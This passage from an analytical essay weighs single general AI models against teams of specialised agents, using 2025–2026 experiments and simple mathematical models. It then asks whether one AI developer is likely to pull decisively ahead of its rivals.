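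The group instead wants a system that can quickly learn any useful task and do it better than people. That sounds a lot like Sutskever's brilliant fifteen-year-old, and a single model might manage it. The group also accepts that a broad system could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example through routing, so its argument no longer requires separate models.

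### A mathematical argument for many agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to prove that a team of specialised agents will beat a single model. Part of their proof concerns conflict between tasks. For example, a model might have one adjustable number, *θ*, and an error of *θ*² on one task and (*θ* − 2)² on another. Two specialised models, one with *θ* = 0 and the other with *θ* = 2, would each make no error on their own task. A single model that weights both tasks equally would have *θ* = 1 and an error of 1 on each. Liao and colleagues derive a general penalty of this kind, which they call the "Average Trap".

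A model with two parameters, one for each task, avoids the trap. Large networks have billions, and many different settings can do a given task equally well, so some settings may do both tasks perfectly. The proof rules this out by assuming that error rises in every direction around each task's best setting. Later it assumes that the model has more than enough parameters to fit all its training data. Such a model usually has many equally good settings, so the two assumptions are hard to reconcile.

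The rest of the proof concerns how much data a model needs. Describing a case in full may take *D* numbers, although the cases in any one task vary in only *d* ways. Liao and colleagues estimate that after *N* examples the single model's error is roughly *N*^(−1/*D*), while the error of *K* specialists is roughly *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*). With *D* = 20, *d* = 4, *K* = 5 and 100 million examples, these formulas give an error of 0.40 for the single model and 0.05 for the specialists.

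Most of this gap arises because each specialist starts with the right four numbers for its task, while the single model has to cover all twenty dimensions, including vast regions where no real case occurs. But the proof assumes that every real case falls in the small regions, and a single model would train on those cases too. Even a crude program that copied the answer from the most similar earlier case would usually find a close match, so a single model should get much of the same benefit.

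The specialists also need somebody to divide the tasks perfectly and a router that sends each case to the right specialist. Liao and colleagues estimate the harm from routing errors and conclude that the best number of agents is neither very small nor very large. But both terms of their formula grow with the number of agents, *K*, so the best number would be one unless finer divisions also made each task simpler. Their estimate of the harm from routing errors also starts from the assumption that tasks have no features in common. Learning chemistry could then never help with medicine, which rules out the main advantage of a single model.

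Even if every step of the argument held, it would show that dividing up the work is efficient, but a single mixture-of-experts model also divides up the work, and Liao and colleagues cite the success of such models as support. They add that agents can use tools and work in several stages, but copies of one general model can do the same.

### Eleven million calls

The strongest practical case for specialised models is that much of an agent's work is routine, such as pulling the date out of a form or turning a request into a command for another program. Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that small language models can do many of these jobs well enough and far more cheaply than large ones.

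Whether building a specialised model saves money depends heavily on how many calls the customer makes. As an invented example, suppose that a call to a general model costs 2 cents and a call to a small specialist costs 0.2 cents, a saving of $0.018 per call. If the specialist costs $200,000 to build, it pays for itself after about 11 million calls ($200,000 / $0.018).

| Calls per day | Time until the specialist has paid for itself |
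|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 years |
| 10,000 | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 16 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 11 days |

Falling prices weaken the case for the specialist in the middle rows of the table. At 10,000 calls a day, the specialist saves about $66,000 in its first year. If the prices of both models then halve every year, so does the saving, and the total never exceeds about $131,000, so the company never recovers its $200,000. The saving also disappears if the specialist makes one more error per thousand calls than the general model and each error costs $18 to fix.

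But distillation can make a specialist much cheaper to build, because the general model supplies the training examples. If building one costs $2,000, the break-even point falls to about 111,000 calls, which a busy company might make in a day. Better general models could therefore lead to more specialists, though most of the specialists' ability would still come from the general models.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

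Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about several of these matters in their debate, and enough has happened since then to score some of their predictions.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people build AI by writing down facts for it? | No | It looks promising | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Unlikely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress need huge computing power? | No, mainly better algorithms | Yes, with many small improvements | Hanson |
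| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Much less than people think | Yes | Hanson, so far |
| Will a system that matches people at research also be able to do other jobs? | Yes | Ability comes from many specific parts | Yudkowsky |

The row about writing down facts refers to Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common knowledge by hand in logical form. Hanson admired it, but Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. Language models have since far surpassed it.

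Yudkowsky did badly at predicting how much computing power AI would need. He guessed that a roughly human-level AI could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. That may still be possible in principle, but AI progress since 2012 has come from running fairly simple methods on enormous numbers of chips.

He also expected different AIs to store what they learn in ways that other AIs couldn't use. Today nearly all leading models have similar designs, and developers routinely build new systems on top of old ones. They can sometimes combine two fine-tuned models by averaging their parameters, though this generally works only if both started from the same original model.

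The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but language models, which are far more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

Yudkowsky's view on breadth has held up well. He thought that a narrow program could beat people at chess, but that nothing would match them at biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs. AlphaFold is like the chess program, since it does one part of biology superbly but can't plan an experiment. The systems that can help with a whole research project are general models. Hanson could answer that a trained network may contain thousands of specific parts, and he may be right, but those parts came together in one model and nobody had to build them one at a time.

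Yudkowsky has since remarked that GPT-3 was simpler in design and generalised further than he had argued for in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Neither of them had clearly predicted anything like it at the time.

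## Does dividing work among AI agents improve results?

A company that has chosen one general-purpose model can still give a job to a single agent or divide it among several copies of the model working as a team. In experiments since 2025, teams have done far better than a single agent on some tasks and far worse on others. Part of the teams' advantage comes from doing more computing, which a single agent could also do.

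### Teams with bigger budgets

Anthropic's Research feature uses a lead agent that plans a search, starts several helpers to look for different things at once, and writes an answer from their reports. In June 2025 the company reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team found the answers by dividing the question into separate searches, while the single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed.

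But the team probably did much more computing than the single agent. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many. If those averages held in the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On a different test, finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help to "spend enough tokens to solve the problem". So a team is a practical way to use more tokens on a question, but the result doesn't show that it would beat one agent using the same number.

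Coordinating the agents was also hard. Early versions of the lead agent sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. When it gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic improved coordination by having the lead agent give each helper a goal, a format for its answer and clear limits to its task.

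### Teams with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computing. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. Single agents and teams got the same tools, the same prompts and the same total budget for reasoning, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. There were four team designs:

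- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also talk to one another.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with the best team design | Change with the worst team design |
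|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%. Across all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

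The agents' records suggest why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. To assess a merger, one agent read the news, another searched the companies' official filings, and a third worked out the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' results, and an orchestrator combined everything at the end. A single agent had to look at these sources one at a time and didn't examine any of them in enough depth.

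In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid. A team of agents split the same task, with one handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did anything useful. The agents' messages used up tokens that the team needed for planning.

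More generally, when each step of a job depends on the last, an agent has to know exactly what has happened so far. A single agent has the whole history, but an agent in a team often has only another agent's summary, and a detail missing from that summary can cause errors in every later step. This explanation is plausible, but the statistics support it less well than the examples do. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each task a complexity score meant to reflect how far its steps depend on one another. Finance scored 0.41 and Minecraft 0.42, almost the same, even though the two tasks seem to have had different results because their steps depend on one another to different degrees.

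They also concluded that adding agents usually makes results worse once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the software and command-line tests. But on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded well over 45% of the time, the best team design did slightly better. The statistical effect behind the rule also became uncertain when the analysis accounted for having only six kinds of task.

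The small budget is a bigger limitation. Four agents that share 4,800 tokens have 1,200 each, about two pages of text, and their messages must fit into that too. A team could do badly under those conditions and still be useful on a job with a budget of billions of tokens. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found even less reason to use a team. They tested questions that need a chain of facts, such as the population of the town where a film's director was born. Each system got a fixed number of thinking tokens, which teams had to divide among their members. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, teams that debated 38.0%, and teams that passed the work from one agent to the next 37.6%. Teams were ahead with only 100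 tokens, but that was too few for any system to reason usefully.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On one set of questions, two of the team designs scored 66% with a budget of 500 tokens, against 60% for a single agent. Tran and Kiela noticed that a single Gemini agent tended to stop reasoning long before it reached its limit, while a team, which calls the model several times, produced more visible reasoning under the same limit. The teams may therefore have used more tokens than the single agent, even though their budgets were equal.

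### A theorem in favour of one agent

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to prefer a single agent. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has read and thought so far, and *M* the messages that a team would pass on instead. The messages are made from *C*, so they can't contain any information about *Y* that *C* lacks. In the notation of information theory,

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

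where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent could always write the team's messages itself and then ignore everything else, so an ideal single agent can't do worse.

The theorem is correct, but it applies less to real agents than it seems to. An agent can have information without having worked out what follows from it. A large number determines its prime factors, for example, but a message stating those factors could save years of computing. The theorem also assumes that one agent has all the information and uses it perfectly. Tran and Kiela accept that models often overlook details in long or cluttered text, and they expect teams to become competitive when that happens. Anthropic's question about board members is such a case, because each helper could concentrate on a few companies.

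### One writer, many advisers

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents at about the same time as Anthropic argued for them. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of building a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in the original. Even if both agents see the full instructions, they may choose different visual styles, because every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down.

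Yan offered no measurements, but the argument explains why software is harder to divide than research, since two halves of a program can clash in a way that two lists of board members can't. Anthropic agreed that most coding had fewer parts that agents could do at the same time than research did.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had working teams of agents, which do best when one agent does all the writing and the others advise or check it. When one copy of Devin reviews code that another has written, it finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Cognition has also had Claude and GPT models consult each other, since some models are better at finding bugs and others at writing tests. A manager agent can now also divide up a larger job, but Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

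This arrangement keeps decisions in one place while several agents contribute ideas. In terms of control, it is much closer to one system than to a market of agents, even when the advisers are different models.

### How much faster can a team be?

Equal budgets are a fair way to compare costs, but many people use a team because they want the job done sooner. Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human supervision, gives the most they can gain. If a share *s* of a job has to be done in sequence and *n* agents divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

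1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 10 hours of that work must be done in sequence. Splitting the rest among 10,000 agents would cut it from 90 hours to about half a minute, but the sequential work would still take 10 hours. The team would be about ten times as fast as one agent, and a million agents would hardly be faster.

| Agents | 10% in sequence | 1% in sequence | 0.1% in sequence |
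|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times as fast | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 91 times | 500 times |
| 10,000 | 10 times | 99 times | 909 times |

The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system waited for each batch of helpers to finish before it continued, so one slow search could delay the whole team. For a very large team, removing such a delay can help more than adding thousands of agents.

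Amdahl's law also overestimates the speedup from adding agents, because it leaves out the work of communicating. In the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns to finish a task. They fitted a formula to the results for small teams, 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns for a team of *n* agents, which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The work of coordinating therefore grows faster than the team. In their tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, results improved as teams grew to seven agents and then got worse.

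*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number for a different measure. When building applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. The total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, so teams of eight didn't necessarily build the cheapest applications, and token use doesn't measure how good the applications were.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

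The best-known teams of 2026 had dozens, hundreds or thousands of agents, which is surprising if teams get worse beyond seven or eight members. The largest worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. On 1 September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved that a smooth fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in finite time.

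OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that all the agents ran the same internal model, though the company switched them to a further trained version during the run. They differed in their instructions. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, and others tried to prove that they don't. Agents could send messages only within their own group.

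People made several important decisions. OpenAI's researchers started the project after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They gave the agents some easier questions too, and nearly 100 agents solved one of them, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

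The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents shared this equally, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent about three messages an hour. They spent very little of their effort communicating, which may be how such a large team avoided the growing overhead that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a single agent, and a fair one would be hard to run. A single agent would need about 100 years to use the same total budget as ten thousand agents working for 88 hours.

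### Choosing from a map of theorems

Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a team's organisation matters. In August 2026, before the run with a thousand agents, dozens of agents, all copies of one general-purpose research model, worked on the proof for 11 days. They made some progress at first, but soon lost track of each other's work and stopped collaborating effectively. These early attempts produced only about 7% of the substantial lines in the final proof.

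Anthropic then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could see which statements still needed a proof, choose one, and rely on statements that other agents had not yet proved. The platform kept a record of the whole project, so an agent didn't have to remember it or ask what to do next.

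The agents had no fixed specialities. Peng occasionally told them which part was urgent, for example by asking them to "push" one theorem "to be done soon". The final proof used 29,500 smaller theorems, and the agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, roughly 200,000 per theorem. Thousands of small, precisely defined jobs are nearly ideal for a team. These jobs also came from centuries of mathematics, because the agents were following a simplified version of a proof that people already had.

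The later run was about nine times as fast and probably used at least ten times as many agents. But the later team had a head start from the earlier proof, so the comparison can't show how well the work divides among agents.

Each company's team consisted of many copies of one model, with shared goals and some human direction. The teams show that many agents can work together on one very hard problem, but they provide little evidence that the agents have to be different specialists. Each team was one system in breadth, number of models and ownership, and close to one in control, since people chose its goal and moved its agents around.

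Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because a program can check the result. Yan says the most impressive demonstrations in software, such as a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, also have a simple test of success, unlike most commercial software.

### When agents make the same mistakes

Without such a test, a team of agents might trust the answer that most of its members give. This works well only if the agents make different mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same things, and this is fairly common even among models from different companies.

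Suppose *n* agents each estimate a number. Their errors all have the same variance, *v*, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *r*. The variance of the average error is then

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

With *m* fully independent agents it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent agents the team is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 voters whose errors correlate at 0.6, the formula gives 100/60.4, or about 1.7 independent opinions. A million voters would also be worth about 1.7. The formula is only a rough guide for votes between right and wrong answers, but correlated errors still limit the benefit of adding voters.

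This formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law with *r* in place of *s*, so the table of speeds above also shows how many independent opinions a group of agents is worth. If the agents' errors correlate at only 0.1, 10,000 agents are worth about ten independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, measured how often their mistakes coincide. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. The 60% leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it isn't the *r* in the formula. The study also found that more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. This similarity limits how much reliability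 can be gained by asking several leading models the same question.

Models can give similar answers even to questions that have no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were variations on two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. This fits Sutskever's remark that existing language models are strikingly similar.

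Mixing models might still help, but the evidence is thin. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web searches. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the teams' stronger members. Combining a strong model with a weaker one adds variety but also bad answers, so a better test would combine models that are equally good and fail in different ways.

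Copies of one model can also differ because they have read different things. Cognition found that its reviewing agent worked best when it shared no context with the agent that had written the code. Yan suggests that a fresh copy isn't distracted by hours of earlier work and is more likely to question the instructions. The reviewer finds two bugs per change, so the copies don't make all the same errors. But Cognition counted only the bugs that the reviewer found, so the count leaves out any that both copies missed.

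When agents make the same mistakes, a wrong answer can look well supported. A reliable checker makes shared mistakes much less dangerous, because one correct answer is then enough, but they still waste computing power. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of producing a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If all 100 agents try the same approach, the chance may stay close to 1%, so OpenAI had good reason to encourage its groups to try different approaches.

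### A debate inside one model

Some researchers think that a single model already contains something like a team. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this text often reads like people arguing. In a chemistry problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own previous step by writing, "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such exchanges help models reason.

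The researchers collected the reasoning of several models on 8,262 problems. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. The two reasoning models did these things much more often than ordinary models. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer questions and 21 points more likely to change perspective. The researchers adjusted for length, so these differences weren't simply because R1 wrote more.

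Gemini also estimated how many different voices were in each text. To test this ability, the researchers gave it transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the truth, with a correlation of 0.86. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. So Gemini can tell real speakers apart fairly well, but that doesn't prove that a text written by one model contains separate speakers, since one novelist can write a convincing argument between two characters.

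In the main experiment, the researchers changed the internal activity of a smaller model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into thousands of patterns that people can try to interpret. They chose a pattern that appears with words like "Oh!", when a speaker in a conversation expresses surprise or sudden understanding, and strengthened or weakened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

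| Change to the surprise pattern | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the pattern also produced more questions, changes of perspective and conflict in the model's reasoning, and the model solved twice as many puzzles.

It is less clear that conversation caused the gain. The model did only about 4 percentage points better when the researchers strengthened other conversational patterns, chosen at random, than when they strengthened random patterns unrelated to conversation. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems specific to surprise. The model also checked its results far more often when the surprise pattern was stronger. A person working alone can also think "Oh!", notice a mistake and start again, so this behaviour doesn't require a society.

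In another experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. It began to question and contradict itself more often, although the reward didn't directly encourage this. Before the same training, they also gave some models example solutions written as dialogues and gave others monologues. One small Llama model solved 40% of the puzzles after the dialogues, while a similar one stayed at around 18% after the monologues. With a small Qwen model, the lead was only 38% to 28% early in training, and a version that had seen no examples eventually caught up with the one given dialogues. The dialogue format can help small models learn, but the size of the benefit varies a lot.

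In an essay that shares two authors with the study, Evans and colleagues treat these results as evidence that intelligence is social even inside a single model. Kim, Lai and colleagues are more cautious in the study itself. They decline to say whether the texts come from a group of simulated people or from one mind that imagines a group, and they consider the distinction unclear.

By every measure used so far, this is one model playing several parts. The voices share one set of parameters, each has access to everything the others have written, and a single reward trained them all. None has private information or a separate memory, and none can run on its own.

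The results support the idea that disagreement improves reasoning, but that disagreement can apparently come from a single model. Tran and Kiela found something similar when they told a single agent to list and judge several interpretations of a question before answering. This improved the results of Gemini models in most cases, but not those of the open-weight models. Splitting the debate between two agents didn't help, since with 500 tokens the pair did slightly worse on average than a single agent that simply thought the question through.

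## Will one developer pull ahead of the rest?

A team of agents can work as one system inside a company without giving that company control of the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run huge numbers of copies of their own models, and they compete with one another. Who will own the most capable AI depends on how fast each developer improves its models and how fast its rivals can copy them. Bostrom's route to a singleton, for example, requires one project to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

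### What favours the leader

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 10 million. Training costs the first developer $10 per customer and the second $100. If they charge the same prices, the larger one has far more money left for its next model.

Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that the concentration of the AI industry is not a temporary flaw in the market, because developers improve their models mainly by scaling up, which favours companies with capital, chips and data. Early investments also make later ones more productive. The argument explains well why so few companies compete at the top, but not why there should be only one. Moggi describes an oligopoly, a market with a handful of sellers.

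Chips are scarce even for the richest developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI agents, says that computing power limits progress and may matter more as other limits ease. In August, new security rules sharply reduced the number of chips used for work on the company's strongest class of models. Within a week, other work was using about 85% of the freed capacity.

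Customers bring in money for more chips, which lead to better models and more customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel, but it hasn't stopped a later starter from growing much faster than the early leader. According to the same article, OpenAI, which had the first big success with ChatGPT, has been growing its revenue three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic's has been growing tenfold.

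Customers also supply data. The developer of a coding agent can see which suggestions programmers accept and train the next version on them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers who keep their parameters private might use such feedback to outdo open-weight models in at least one area.

Finally, a developer can use its best model to help build the next one. If this works much better for the leader than for everyone else, a small lead could grow by itself, much as Hanson imagined with UberTool.

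### What helps rivals catch up

Ideas spread through publications. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

Ideas also spread when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other top researchers were leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had recently left to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI. Researchers who leave still need computing power, though, which Discovery Loop gets from Google.

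A rival can also distil a model it doesn't own by paying for access and training its own model on the answers. Developers forbid this and try to detect it, but they can't sell access without revealing the answers. Open-weight releases help rivals even more by letting them skip most of the cost of training.

Many customers use models from several developers. Cognition, for example, uses both Claude and GPT models, and a company can often switch models by sending the same prompt to a different address. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. The developer with the best model may therefore earn little extra from routine work, however large its lead.

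### Making and buying

Hanson compared the fear of one dominant AI with an older fear about companies. He recalled on Overcoming Bias that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giants that ran everything. Capitalism has since produced some enormous companies, but nothing so extreme.

Economists explain a firm's size partly by what it can make more cheaply than it can buy. A firm does better to make something itself if the product has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or if nobody can write a useful contract for it. An AI developer can buy electricity because a contract can easily specify how much and when, but it keeps its most important research in-house because nobody can specify a discovery in advance. Hanson wrote that smaller firms tend to be more efficient where neither reason applies. He also listed policies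 that make technology companies larger than they need to be, such as rules with high fixed compliance costs, and thought that people who fear large AI providers should start with those policies.

The comparison is a good reason not to assume that the biggest competitor always absorbs the rest, but it applies better to a whole economy than to one industry. Two operating systems run nearly all smartphones, although their makers buy parts from hundreds of other companies. AI could also change what is cheaper for firms to buy than to make. Firms will buy more if agents make contracts easier to write and check, and will make more themselves if agents make a huge organisation easier to run.

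### Why AI could favour head office

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect powerful AI to make central control more efficient. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge needed is spread among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. For example, a shopkeeper might know that a certain customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, while a distant executive would not.

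AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. It turns local knowledge into data that a company can store, copy and send to head office. It can also analyse far more of this data than any human manager could, so head office can use what it receives.

Their model has a head office and two managers, who might each run a café. All three decide how much effort to invest before they settle how to share the proceeds. Ownership matters because it determines what each could earn without the others. A manager who owns the café and its ovens has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because that knowledge would still be profitable if the deal with head office collapsed.

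Suppose that running the cafés jointly multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and that a manager alone could obtain a share *α* of what the effort is worth with head office's help. The part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is then proportional to:

- *λ*/6 if head office owns both cafés
- 1/6 + *α*/2 if each manager owns one

The fractions come from a standard rule that gives each party its average contribution to the groups it could join. Head office's incentive is at least as strong when it owns everything, so central ownership is certain to produce more if *λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, which simplifies to *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. Joint running would have to raise the value by more than 60% if a manager alone could get 20% of it, but any gain would be enough if a manager alone could get nothing.

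But this calculation holds only if head office can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, its ovens are useless without somebody who knows what to bake, and local ownership produces more, as Hayek would have expected. AI makes this knowledge transferable, which restores the case for central ownership.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but note that studies of concentration don't yet measure the effects of AI that can do all human mental work.

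The theory is mainly about companies that use AI, not the ones that develop it. One chain could own every café in a country and still rent its models from three competing developers. For developers, the theory implies that if AI records and takes over what researchers know how to do, the company keeps that knowledge when they leave. Researchers moving to rivals is one of the main ways ideas spread, and it would then matter less.

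### How a small lead grows

Suppose a developer starts 10% ahead of its rival. Its capability doubles every four months, and the rival's doubles every six. After *t* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

1.1 × 2^(*t*/4) / 2^(*t*/6) = 1.1 × 2^(*t*/12)

After two years this is 1.1 × 2², or 4.4. The head start adds little, since the factor would be 4 if the two had started level. If both doubled every four months, the leader would still be only 10% ahead after two years. So the lead grows only if the leader keeps doubling faster than the other developer.

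Now suppose the rival can copy anything the leader could do *d* months earlier. It might hire the leader's staff, read its papers or distil its models. The rival is then never more than *d* months behind, and the leader's advantage can't exceed 2^(*d*/4).

| Delay before the rival can copy | Leader's advantage after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| It never copies | 4.4 times | 17.6 times |
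| 12 months | 4.4 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

A 12-month delay makes no difference in the first two years, because the rival's own work keeps it within nine months of the leader. With shorter delays, the leader's advantage soon stops growing.

Copying protects the rival less if the leader speeds up, because a fixed delay, like the head starts in Bostrom's argument, then leaves a larger gap in capability. If the leader's capability doubled every month, a three-month delay would leave the rival behind by a factor of 8. To stop the gap from growing, the rival would have to copy faster too, which may not be possible if copying involves building data centres or waiting for the leader to release something. The model also treats capability as one quantity, which doesn't fit the real leads very well.

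### The leads in late 2026

The top three developers are close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it took first place, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Fable 5.1, the closest Google had been to the front since February. By then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra.

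These gaps are small compared with the one between closed and open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of 8 points behind, which Epoch AI equates to four months. At that rate, OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic amounted to about a month.

The leader also depends on the subject. On Epoch's separate scores, Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Kan and colleagues' own test, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in late November but did badly at software engineering.

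Estimates of how far open-weight models are behind closed models vary more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a long-run index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis and looks for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at computer security. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with published questions from tests with private ones.

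| Source | What it compares | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, on 3 December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on its general index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
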